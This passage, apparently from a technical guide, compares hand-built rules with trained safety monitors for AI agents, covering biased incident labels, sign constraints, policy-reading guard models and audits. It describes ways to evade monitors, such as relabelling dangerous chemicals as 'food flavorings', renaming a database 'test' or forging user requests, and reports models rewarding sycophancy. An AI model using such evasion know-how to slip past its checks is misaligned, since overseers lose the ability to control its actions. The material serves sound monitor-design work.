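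Two monitors can also learn different things from the same policy. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe and a small language model on data from the same constitution. The probe stopped almost as many attacks as the language model but flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe may have relied more on a conversation's topic, but the researchers did not test this.

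A label for a whole conversation can be wrong for part of it. Two conversations may open with the same harmless questions before one of them turns harmful. If a monitor scores each word, ordinary training would push its scores for the shared opening towards 50%, because the same words are labelled harmful in one conversation and harmless in the other. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by concentrating training on the passages that the monitor is most confident are harmful.

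In the latest version, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system then combines their scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the first version. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, while 695,000 attempts on an older system had revealed 13. This is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because at the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 weaknesses on average, with a 12% chance of finding at most one.

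Some of the older system's weaknesses came from missing information, which better labels could not have fixed. One of its classifiers received only the model's replies, so attackers told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The new classifier receives each reply together with the request.

Labels written from a policy therefore prevent wrong signs caused by biased records. They do not determine a ranking that the policy leaves open or stop a monitor from learning a shortcut.

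### Labels with a recorded derivation

When a language model judges cases directly, the team gets a verdict but no reliable record of how the model reached it. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) splits the judgment into steps that other people can check. The paper uses this method to create training data for a chatbot by choosing the better of two replies, but the method would also suit a monitor's labels.

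1. A language model records the topic of the request and nine yes-or-no facts, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the reply is a refusal.
2. Eight hand-written rules turn these facts into one of five verdicts. For example, refusing to explain a method on a sensitive topic is a "justified refusal".
3. A fixed ranking of the verdicts determines which reply is better.

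The researchers store the facts, the rules and the ranking behind every label. Anyone can recompute the label without the language model and find the step they disagree with.

The researchers used a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to show that rules with different verdicts can never apply to the same case. They also found that 476 of the 5,120 possible combinations of facts match no rule. Many of these gaps involve plain questions about a sensitive topic that don't ask for a method or mention study, history or fiction. A team can find such gaps before labeling any data, which it can't do with a prompted judge.

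Stored facts can also reveal inconsistent readings. Lyu and Rahmani first had the model describe the request separately for each reply. In 291 of 481 pairs, it described the same request in two different ways. When they had it describe each request once, without seeing the replies, 65 of the 465 usable labels reversed.

The model can still get the facts wrong. On 200 prompts, the researchers compared its answers with the majority view of six people. The model wrongly reported a request for step-by-step instructions 43 times and never missed a real one. On a sensitive topic, this error can turn "helpful compliance" into "harmful compliance", so the label would favor a refusal.

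The model also failed to return usable facts for eight of the 200 prompts, all from the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. It refused or offered support instead of classifying them. This did not happen with any of the 356 prompts used to create the training data, but a team that dropped such failures without looking at them could lose about a third of its examples of a very serious harm.

A chatbot trained on these labels refused 40.5% of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones. A version trained on the same language model's direct judgments of the replies refused 45.6%, and both versions refused about 85% of toxic prompts. The comparison may favor the rules because the researchers used them to select the pairs.

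If the facts are correct, no label can contradict the rules. Misread facts can still produce wrong signs, and a monitor trained on correct labels can still learn a shortcut.

### Features from a rubric

In the admissions study described earlier, Isley and colleagues raised men's scores, lowered women's, and showed that models trained on the application texts reproduced the bias. To correct this, they replaced the texts with 396 measures that admissions officers consider relevant. They started from the officers' scoring guide, watched the officers at work, and added missing information when an early model's results differed sharply from the officers' judgments. A language model then extracted 335 measures from transcripts, 39 from letters of recommendation, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés.

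The usual alternative is a general text embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. Embeddings revealed far more about gender than the rubric did.

| What the model sees | AUROC for guessing an applicant's gender |
|---|---|
| Text embeddings | 99.6% |
| Text embeddings after removing names, pronouns and similar clues | 81.3% |
| Rubric measures | 61.7% |

However much bias the researchers added, changing an application from male to female hardly affected the rubric model's prediction. The classes it admitted were also more gender-balanced and had higher original scores than those chosen by any of the other methods, which included removing clues to gender from the texts and forcing the embeddings to be uncorrelated with gender.

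When the scores were strongly biased, the rubric model predicted them less accurately than the embedding model did, but it predicted the original scores more accurately. A team that chose its model by testing on held-out biased scores would therefore have picked the wrong one. Adding the embeddings to the rubric also worsened predictions of the original scores. This fits the finding by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues that leaving out features can help when labels are biased. Once the rubric covers what the officers look for, the rest of the text adds little information about merit but a lot about gender.

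The original scores came from the same officers whose guide shaped the rubric, which may have favored the rubric model. The researchers therefore repeated the test using students' first-year grades in core quantitative courses. The rubric model again selected stronger students than the embedding model did.

A rubric needs to be thorough to be accurate. When the researchers kept only a random tenth of the features, the gender bias stayed near zero but the admitted class had lower scores.

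The most important limit is that biased labels can still distort the weights on legitimate features, as in the earlier public-service example. Isley and colleagues showed this by raising the scores of applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowering everyone else's. The rubric model still treated male and female versions of an application alike, and it admitted more women than the embedding model. But the rubric included applicants' majors, so the model learned to reward the favored majors. As the bias grew, the quality of the admitted class fell, eventually below that of the class chosen by the embedding model.

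The invented incident log has the same problem because its errors depend directly on irreversibility, which belongs in any rubric for dangerous actions. A rubric can remove contradictions caused by irrelevant details, such as command length, but it would leave the −0.70 weight on irreversibility unchanged.

A rubric at least makes it visible when a weight contradicts the designers' criteria. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 rubric items and used 89 of them. Three open models read the constitution, ranked replies by how well they followed it, and scored each reply on the rubric. The researchers then fitted weights that predicted each model's rankings. For Google's Gemma, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) had a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. The weight was near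 zero for Qwen and negative for gpt-oss. These weights were for training chatbots, but a monitor trained on Gemma's rankings could learn the same mistake.

### Constraints on the weights

A team that finds a wrong sign can forbid it and train again. For logistic regression, training with sign constraints means solving this problem:

minimise −Σ [Lᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − Lᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] over b₀, b₁, …, bₙ

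subject to bⱼ ≥ 0 for each feature that should raise the danger score, and bⱼ ≤ 0 for each feature that should lower it.

Lᵢ is the label of case i, and pᵢ is the probability the monitor gives it. The sum measures how badly the probabilities fit the labels, as in ordinary training. Designers can write other criteria in the same form. "Irreversibility counts at least as much as leaving the project" becomes b(irreversible) ≥ b(outside), and "irreversibility at least doubles the odds" becomes b(irreversible) ≥ 0.69.

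To see what constraints do, suppose a fifth of the actions in the invented log reach outside the project. As before, reviewers stop 90% of the harmful irreversible actions.

| Kind of action | Actions | Harmful if nobody steps in | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, outside | 400 | 80 | 8 |
| Irreversible, inside | 1,600 | 120 | 12 |
| Reversible, outside | 1,600 | 64 | 64 |
| Reversible, inside | 6,400 | 96 | 96 |

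The next table shows the weights that training produces, and how well each monitor ranks the actions by actual harm.

| Training | Weight on irreversible | Weight on outside | AUROC on actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 1.72 | 1.07 | 0.73 |
| Incident log, no constraints | −0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Incident log, no negative weights | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Incident log, irreversibility must count at least as much | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

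Under the sign constraint, training sets the irreversibility weight to zero, the lowest value allowed, because the fit to the log gets steadily worse as the weight rises from −0.71. The monitor no longer treats irreversible actions as safer, but it ignores irreversibility altogether. It still scores a reversible action outside the project above an irreversible one inside it, which contradicts a criterion that ranks irreversibility first.

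Adding the ranking constraint raises the AUROC much more, almost to the level that correct labels would give. But training satisfies the constraint with a tie, partly by cutting the weight on leaving the project, which had been about right. The risk estimates are also far too low. The monitor gives irreversible actions outside the project a 3% chance of harm, when the true figure is 20%.

The designers could require a larger weight on irreversibility. But with this log, training would set the weight to exactly the minimum they required, so they would in effect be choosing it by hand.

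Constraints work better when the labels are sound and the wrong sign comes from chance or overlapping features. In the earlier linear example, "no backup exists" had a weight of 0.39 and irreversibility had a weight of −0.11. If the designers forbid negative weights, these become 0.30 and 0, and the share of variance explained falls only from 9.4% to 9.0%. If a small sample contains no harmful irreversible actions, a constraint also stops the weight on irreversibility from falling without limit.

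A constraint, like the bounds in SafetyAnalyst and Annotator Policy Models, also hides evidence of bad labels. A team should therefore fit the model without constraints first and find out why any weight has the wrong sign.

Even giving a weight the correct sign may not be enough to change behavior. Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version with sign constraints that ruled out a positive weight on sycophancy. But to make the trained chatbots less sycophantic, they subtracted a penalty whose size they chose by hand. The stronger the penalty, the less a chatbot's rating of a text depended on whether the user claimed to like it.

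For models that are not weighted sums, the equivalent is a monotonicity constraint:

f(x′) ≥ f(x) whenever x′ differs from x only in having a higher value of the constrained feature.

Common software for training collections of decision trees can enforce this constraint. On the incident log, such a model would at best give the same score to reversible and irreversible actions that were otherwise alike. A guard model that reads raw text has no separate input for irreversibility, so the team cannot apply the constraint to it directly.

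### When a feature makes a case safer

Some designers forbid all negative weights, which assumes that no feature makes a case safer. Because features can then only raise the score, an attacker cannot lower it by adding harmless material or claiming good intentions.

But some facts make an action safer. In the first invented monitor, a user's request has a weight of −1. If the designers forbade negative weights, the monitor would treat requested and unrequested actions alike. They could avoid this by rewording the feature as "the user did not ask for it", as in the hand-built rule. But an attacker who can forge a request would then benefit as much as before, so the rewording would lose the security benefit of forbidding negative weights.

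A feature is harder to handle when it should raise the suspicion score in some cases and lower it in others, as in the earlier example of deleting leaked passwords. The team needs a separate feature with a negative weight for the exception, and should count the exception only when the monitor can verify it. Otherwise, if installing software is an exception to a rule about network calls, an attacker can evade the rule just by making a theft look like an installation.

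### Policies that the monitor reads

A monitor can also read the criteria with each case, so the designers can change them by editing a document instead of retraining the monitor. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. More recent models apply the idea to agents. *AdaGuard* (2026) reads a user's rules and the record of an agent's work, then lists the rules the agent broke. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) trains a guard that checks a tool call before it runs. Judging its training cases requires reading the details of a call, since a policy may allow money transfers only up to a certain amount.

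A general-purpose model may do this job better than a specialised one. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* presents BELLS, a benchmark from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, which tested commercial and open-source supervisors in early 2025. Half of the score depends on avoiding false alarms on harmless prompts, and the other half is split equally between catching direct harmful requests and catching those inside jailbreaks. Frontier models that were simply asked to classify each prompt as harmful or benign beat the specialised supervisors.

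Some of the supervisors learned to recognise the form of an attack instead of its content. They flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it used a jailbreak template, but often missed a direct question about making a bomb. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the direct requests in some highly dangerous categories. Both specialise in detecting attacks, so the test was partly outside their purpose. The researchers could not test Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, and all the systems they tested are now old.

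BELLS also found that models' responses often contradict their own classifications. For about 30% of prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet either answered a request that it had classified as harmful or refused one that it had classified as benign. Mistral Large did so for more than half. This is a reason to have a model classify requests separately instead of relying on it to refuse harmful ones.

However, the BELLS prompt did not include a policy. The models judged harm by what they had learned in training, and did so better than the specialised supervisors. A team with its own criteria needs to know whether a model will follow them when they differ from what it learned in training.

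*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by deleting only the rule that a conversation violated. The conversation then complied with the policy, so the verdict should have changed to "safe".

| Model | Verdicts that changed to "safe" |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a small general model | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning before it answers | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B, trained to apply policies | 36% |

DynaGuard, the specialised guard, was the least responsive to the missing rule. Shuffling the rules, which should not matter, also cut its accuracy from 82% to 74%. The models did use the policy to some extent, because they called nearly everything safe when the researchers removed every rule. But DynaGuard seems to have relied more on having a list of rules than on the content of those rules. The researchers were introducing a competing guard, and they tested only small models.

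Larger models have trouble too. In *SafePyramid*, a model must name every rule that a conversation violates and no others. GPT-5.5 did best of ten general models and five guards that accept custom policies. It was exactly right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent and in 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions. Its score fell to 12.9% when the researchers rewrote the policies with invented concepts, so that it couldn't rely on familiar ideas of harm. That drop may partly reflect the difficulty of learning new terms. Naming the exact set of rules is also harder than deciding whether to block something.

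A team can run the deletion test on its own criteria. For instance, it can show the monitor the same irreversible action under two policies, one that requires review and one that allows the action, and count the case as correct only if both verdicts are right. A monitor that flags the action both times is applying a learned notion of harm instead of the policy. Such pairs are also useful for training. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies different policies to the same image and finds that matched pairs, in which one policy passes the image and the other blocks it, are essential for making a guard adapt reliably.

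When the model reads the policy, the designers don't have to rely on weights fitted to faulty incident logs. They can reverse a wrong sign or add a missing criterion by writing a sentence. But the model can still fail to follow that sentence, or get the order wrong when several rules apply.

### Separate verdicts for each criterion

Designers can avoid relying on the model for the ranking by asking it about each criterion separately and combining the answers with a hand-built formula. Asking hundreds of questions about every action would normally be slow, but Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, built a small model that reads the case once and then answers all the questions in parallel with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". It checks 1,000 criteria in under two seconds.

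The model processes each criterion separately, so adding or reordering criteria cannot change its verdict on any one of them. It also cannot account for exceptions that one criterion creates to another, so the designers have to write these into the formula, where they can also give irreversibility more weight than leaving the project.

A version with 4 billion parameters outperformed GPT-5.4 after further training on a benchmark of 52 criteria from five regulations, so general models do not always perform better. But language models produced the training labels. In an audit of 69 of these labels, 88% matched the majority view of three people. The error rate on a single criterion could be much higher, so a team still has to test each verdict with matched pairs.

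"Not applicable" can also mean either that a criterion is irrelevant or that the record doesn't contain enough information to answer, and the two cases call for different responses. If the monitor can't determine whether a deletion is reversible, the formula should send the case to a person. Pitis and colleagues suggest checking separately whether a criterion applies. For example, the team could ask "Does this action delete anything?" before asking "Can the user undo the deletion?"

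## Deciding between a hand-built rule and a trained monitor

A monitor can apply fixed conditions to some criteria and fitted weights to others, so a team can choose the method separately for each criterion. To choose, the team can ask six questions about each one. The order matters because an early answer can make later questions unnecessary.

1. Is the criterion a forecast about harm, or a commitment that holds whether or not harm follows?
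2. Will the monitor replace existing safeguards or add to them?
3. Are the labels closer to the intended target than the designers' beliefs are?
4. Are there enough cases to fit weights?
5. Will anyone adapt to the monitor?
6. Who must be able to contest its decisions?

### Forecasts and commitments

"Irreversible actions cause more harm" is a forecast, and the designers should give it up if good evidence shows it is wrong. "The agent must get the user's confirmation before buying anything" is a commitment that applies even when the user turns out to be happy with the purchase, so incident data can't refute it. If unconfirmed purchases usually turned out well, a monitor trained to predict harm would learn not to flag them.

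Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, keep compliance and harm apart when they score agents. Compliance is the share of tasks in which an agent breaks none of a fixed list of constraints, whether or not anyone can see harm. The harm score covers only the tasks with a violation:

S_comp = tasks without a violation / all tasks

S_harm = 1 − average severity of the tasks with a violation

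A task's severity is set by its worst violation, with 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The safety score combines S_comp and S_harm as 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm).

Suppose one customer-service agent breaks a constraint in 100 of 1,000 tasks, always with low severity, and another does so in 25 of 1,000, always with high severity. Both have a safety score of 0.975, but their compliance scores are 0.90 and 0.975. A company that has promised never to change an account without checking the customer's identity needs the compliance score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability average and treat it as a hard constraint, because an average can hide catastrophic behavior that occurs 1% of the time.

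A program can enforce many commitments without any training. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined the written policies of agents for customer service, in-car assistance and medical records. Fixed checks could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), and all but five of those needed only simple checks, such as comparing the name on a ticket with the name of the user who wants to cancel it. When the requirements appeared only in the agent's instructions, agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. The checks eliminated a large class of these violations without lowering the share of tasks the agents completed.

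The other 33 requirements mostly concerned tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. For example, an airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer "explicitly" asks for it. A team can have a learned judge decide what counts as asking, or write a cruder rule that allows compensation only when the customer types the word "compensation".

The 74% may not carry over to a programming agent. A language model wrote the medical policy, and of the 80 safety benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 85% stated no checkable requirement. The only five that stated general, checkable rules were for agents with a narrow job and few tools. One of the benchmarks marks it as a privacy violation to ask whether a sales lead is qualified, but in another task it expects an answer to a nearly identical question. A monitor trained on those labels has no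 consistent standard to learn because they contradict each other.

A team can classify a criterion against irreversible actions by asking its designers what they would do if a trustworthy study found that irreversible actions did less harm than reversible ones. If they would drop the criterion, it is a forecast about harm. If they would keep part of it because they think users should make the final decision on anything they can't undo, it combines a forecast with a commitment, and the designers should write the two down separately.

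Public policy often combines prediction with other reasons. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. Older people got them early because age predicts death from the disease, but health workers got them first, partly as a reward for the risks they had taken. A model that ranked people by their risk of death would not have accounted for that reward.

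### A second check or a replacement

The right labels for a forecast depend on what the monitor is for. In the invented incident log example, a team that only wants a second check behind its reviewers does better with the trained monitor, even though that monitor gives irreversibility a negative weight. The team should record that this choice is valid only while the review continues, because somebody may later cite the monitor's good results as a reason to cut the reviewers.

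If the monitor will replace the reviewers, its designers need to know what would happen without them, but the log records outcomes with the reviewers intervening. Wang and colleagues expect this problem in most important applications, because when a decision matters enough to justify an algorithm, somebody is usually intervening already.

### Two explanations for the same log

So far we have assumed that the designers are right about irreversible actions, but the log would look the same if they were wrong. Suppose only 1% of irreversible actions would do harm, and the 180 actions the reviewers stopped were all harmless.

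| | Designers are right | Designers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions that would do harm | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 20 of 2,000 (1%) |
| Irreversible actions that reviewers stop | 180, all harmful | 180, all harmless |
| Recorded incidents, irreversible | 20 | 20 |
| Recorded incidents, reversible | 160 | 160 |
| Weight fitted to incidents | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Weight if stopped actions count as incidents | +1.69 | +1.69 |
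| Harms the rule catches without reviewers | 200 of 360 | 20 of 180 |
| Harms the trained monitor catches without reviewers | 40 of 360 | 40 of 180 |

Counting stopped actions as incidents, the easy repair described earlier, gives the correct weight only if the designers are right, and the team can't determine from this log whether they are. It needs people who don't know which actions reviewers stopped to judge what each action would have done if nobody had stepped in.

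The number of judgments depends on the harm rates p₁ and p₂ that the team wants to distinguish. For a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 10% and 2%, the formula gives about 135 actions per group, irreversible and reversible. An exact test, which is safer with so few harmful cases, needs about 160 per group. Mistakes by the judges raise the number further. If they wrongly call 5% of harmless actions harmful, the measured rates become 14.5% and 6.9%, and the formula gives about 256 per group.

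The sample must include stopped actions, and the team should sample each group separately. If only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, a simple random sample would need nearly 17,000 actions to include 135 irreversible ones.

Showing that irreversible actions are slightly safer would take much more data, since distinguishing a 1% rate of harm from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 actions per group. But a team can reject its own forecast with far fewer. Among 135 irreversible actions, it should find about 13 or 14 harmful ones if the rate is 10%, and one or two if the rate is 1%. It would find fewer than five only 0.2% of the time if the rate were 10%, and five or more only 1.2% of the time if the rate were 1%.

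Until the team has done the audit, it has to choose without knowing whether the designers are right. Choosing the rule over the trained monitor prevents 160 harms if they are right and results in 20 extra harms if they are wrong. The rule is therefore the better choice as long as the chance that they are right is above one in nine. This calculation counts all harms equally and includes only two possible harm rates, but it shows why a team shouldn't give up a plausible criterion just because it conflicts with a log.

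### Enough cases

If the labels pass the audit, the team can use Dawes's conditions and the later, stricter estimates to decide whether to fit weights, counting incidents as well as actions. The audit's 270 judgments won't be enough training data on their own. They would include about 16 harmful actions, which is enough to determine whether one weight should be positive or negative but too few to fit nine weights.

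Choosing among readable models in advance is also hard. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven readable methods, including logistic regression and small decision trees, on 79 yes-or-no classification problems. It found no stable ranking, and a dataset's size or complexity did not reliably predict which method would perform best. A team therefore has to try several methods on its own audited cases.

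### Adaptation

People change their behavior when a score affects them, and agents can too. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal to allocate donor kidneys based on how many years of life each patient was predicted to gain. It was rejected partly because it would have weakened patients' incentive to look after their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant.

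Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a system people can game probably measures the wrong thing. If a credit score measured creditworthiness properly, people could raise their scores only by becoming more creditworthy. Rudin offers this as a reply to developers who keep a model secret to prevent gaming.

Designers can therefore test each feature of a monitor by finding the easiest way to change it and checking whether that change makes the action safer. An agent that backs up a folder before deleting it lowers its risk score by reducing the danger, while one that renames a customer database "test" lowers its score without making the action any safer. Rudin's reply is weaker against attackers, who will look for any feature they can fake. For actions that must never happen, a fixed check on facts the attacker can't alter is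 better than a trained score because, as Hong and colleagues point out, a monitor that only makes a violation less likely can't rule it out.

### Contesting a decision

A programmer whose command is blocked by a monitor can usually rephrase it or ask a colleague, but a customer whose account has been frozen needs a proper appeal. Wang and colleagues hold that such a person needs the reason for the decision, the data behind it and a way to correct mistakes. They looked at eight prediction systems in areas such as bail, hiring and credit, and none seemed to provide this adequately. Providing it would also take some of the staff time that automation is supposed to save.

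Short formulas make appeals easier because there are fewer facts to get wrong. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks have a 1% chance of mistyping each entry, independent of the others, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% for a formula with three facts.

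People who can read a formula don't necessarily notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people saw models that made identical predictions but showed different amounts of their workings. People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output. But transparency made them worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A team that relies on reviewers to catch a readable monitor's errors should plant some errors and measure how many the reviewers find.

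### What training can find

Designers' intuitions are often wrong, and nobody may notice because rules are rarely tested. Johnson and Zhang argue against the rules that governments use to allocate benefits, and Wang and colleagues take their argument seriously despite being critics of prediction. Officials pick attributes that seem relevant, cut them into categories and combine them with "and" and "or". They seldom state the goal precisely or check whether the rule meets it, so an organised interest group can get its favoured category added. The invented rule that gives irreversibility four points has the same weakness until somebody compares its scores with actual harm.

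Rules also miss interactions and patterns that nobody can put into words. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that researchers spent decades designing features by hand for images and language, and that models that learn their own features then did much better. Much of a safety monitor's input is language. A rule can count the files an agent deletes, but it would be hard to write one that distinguishes a firm instruction from a vague hint.

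A surprising weight may also be a discovery. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) gave an algorithm only defendants' mug shots, and its predictions accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions about whom to jail. They treat such a result as the start of an investigation and offer a procedure for turning it into a hypothesis that people can test.

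A team could investigate a negative weight on irreversibility in the same way. Perhaps agents prepare irreversible steps more carefully, in which case the weight should move toward zero once the monitor has a feature for preparation. But the mug-shot result was about how judges behave, and it doesn't justify jailing people because of their faces. A surprising weight in a monitor trained on reviewers' decisions may likewise reflect how the reviewers decide, not how dangerous the actions are.

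### What a fixed rule protects

The main argument for a hand-built rule is that labels can be wrong in ways that more data won't fix, as the incident log shows. The value judgments in a rule are also easy to see. Anyone can read that irreversibility gets four points and leaving the project gets two, and can object before the rule goes into use. In a trained monitor, the equivalent judgments are in the choice of label and the mix of training cases, where few people look for them.

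People often cite Rudin's paper in support of simple rules, but it defends readable models that learn from data. One example is a three-line rule list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm found it by minimising

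share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it cuts errors by at least one percentage point. According to Rudin, the list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which experts designed by hand. Outsiders can read the trained list but can't inspect COMPAS.

Rudin also limits her claim about accuracy to data with meaningful, structured features, where she says complex models often have no significant advantage. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while understanding the results and repairing the data brought much larger gains. A later survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), extends the claim to difficult image problems. Crook and colleagues doubt that simple models can match complex ones in every field, and the record of language models supports them.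 Rudin's advice is sound for a monitor with nine named features, but a team that uses a short formula in place of a monitor that reads whole conversations should expect to lose accuracy and should measure how much.

Using a readable model also doesn't settle whether the designers are right, because a model fitted to the incident log would have the same weight of −0.70 either way.

Wang and colleagues make a broader case against training. They define predictive optimization as the use of machine learning to predict future outcomes for individual people and make decisions about them. They raise seven objections:

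- Good predictions may not lead to good decisions.
- The label differs from what the developers care about.
- The training data differ from the cases the system will meet.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict.
- Error rates differ between groups in ways that no algorithm can fix.
- People can't effectively contest decisions.
- People game the system.

They found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to show otherwise.

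Most safety monitors fall outside this definition because they judge actions, not people, and many learn from annotators' verdicts instead of later outcomes. A monitor that suspends users because it predicts they will misuse a model would meet the definition. The objection about unpredictability is also weaker for software than for people's lives. Although no one can test in advance what a defendant will do over the next two years, a team can often run a command in a copy of the system and see what it destroys.

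Several of the objections apply equally to hand-built rules, which can target the wrong outcome, go out of date and be gamed. One of the eight cases is COMPAS, which Wang and colleagues describe as machine learning. If Rudin is right that experts designed it, Wang and colleagues' evidence includes a hand-built tool with all the same faults. They acknowledge that fixed categories have drawbacks and suggest combining them with prediction.

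Their proposal about the burden of proof is still useful for monitors. Anyone who wants a fitted weight to override a stated criterion should supply evidence that doesn't come from the training labels. The same requirement should apply to hand-built rules at their first review date.

Choosing whole categories can also work better than making individual predictions when resources are scarce. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes Shirali and colleagues' mathematical model of aid allocation, in which predicting each individual's need works better than choosing whole groups only if the groups differ little and the budget is large. Similarly, if reviewers can check few actions and one kind of action is five times as dangerous as another, flagging every action of the more dangerous kind may work better than scoring each action.

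### From conditions to choices

Where several rows apply to the same criterion, the team should start with the highest.

| Condition | Choice |
|---|---|
| A commitment that a program can check | An absolute condition that no score can override |
| A commitment that takes judgment to apply | A learned detector for that one fact, with a fixed consequence |
| A forecast, for a monitor that only adds to existing safeguards | A monitor trained on recorded incidents, valid while those safeguards last |
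| A forecast, for a monitor that replaces safeguards, before any audit | A hand-built rule, with an audit as soon as possible |
| An audit contradicts the forecast | Drop or rewrite the criterion |
| An audit supports the forecast, but good labels are scarce | Hand-set weights, or a trained model with constraints on its signs and rankings |
| Good labels are plentiful and the features have names | A readable trained model |
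| Good labels are plentiful, but the danger lies in wording or context | A guard model or probe, behind the absolute conditions |

Any of these choices can change depending on whether attackers can adapt and whether outsiders can appeal. If attackers can fake a feature, the team needs a better source for it before setting its weight by hand or fitting it from data. If outsiders can appeal, they must be able to see and correct the facts behind a decision, which favours a short formula even if it is somewhat less accurate.

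### Running both monitors side by side

A team that can't decide can run both, with one acting and the other only recording what it would have done. The absolute conditions stay active.

The comparison is fair only if both monitors flag the same number of actions, so the team sets each threshold to match the reviewers' capacity. It records both scores for each action before any reviewer sees it. Each action then falls into one of four groups: both monitors flag it, only the rule does, only the trained monitor does, or neither does.

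Both monitors catch the harms in the first group and miss those in the last. The difference between them is therefore

harms caught by the rule − harms caught by the trained monitor = harms only the rule flags − harms only the trained monitor flags

A team can compare a hand-built rule with a trained monitor by judging only the actions on which they disagree, which saves a lot of work. Suppose each flags 1,500 of 30,000 actions in a month, and they agree on 900 of those. That leaves 600 actions that only the rule flags and 600 that only the trained monitor flags. The team samples 200 from each set, and reviewers who don't know which monitor flagged each action find 16 harmful actions in the rule's sample and six in the trained monitor's. Across all the disagreements, that implies the rule catches about 48 harmful actions that the trained monitor misses, and misses about 18 that the trained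 monitor catches. The rule therefore catches about 30 more a month, with a 95% interval from roughly 3 to 57. A small sample of the actions that neither flagged is still worth reviewing, because it can reveal dangers that both miss.

The team should not compare the monitors by incident counts, because whichever monitor acts will prevent many of the harms it flags, which will make it look worse than it is.

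Individual disagreements also show what to repair. If only the trained monitor flags an agent sending a summary to a new address, and the judges agree this is harmful, the rule needs a feature for new recipients. If the rule keeps flagging deletions in disposable test environments, it needs a feature for the environment. If the trained monitor gives low scores to harmful irreversible actions that reviewers usually stop, its labels are at fault and the rule should stay as it is. If the judges can't agree on whether an action is harmful, the designers have to clarify the criterion before they change either monitor.
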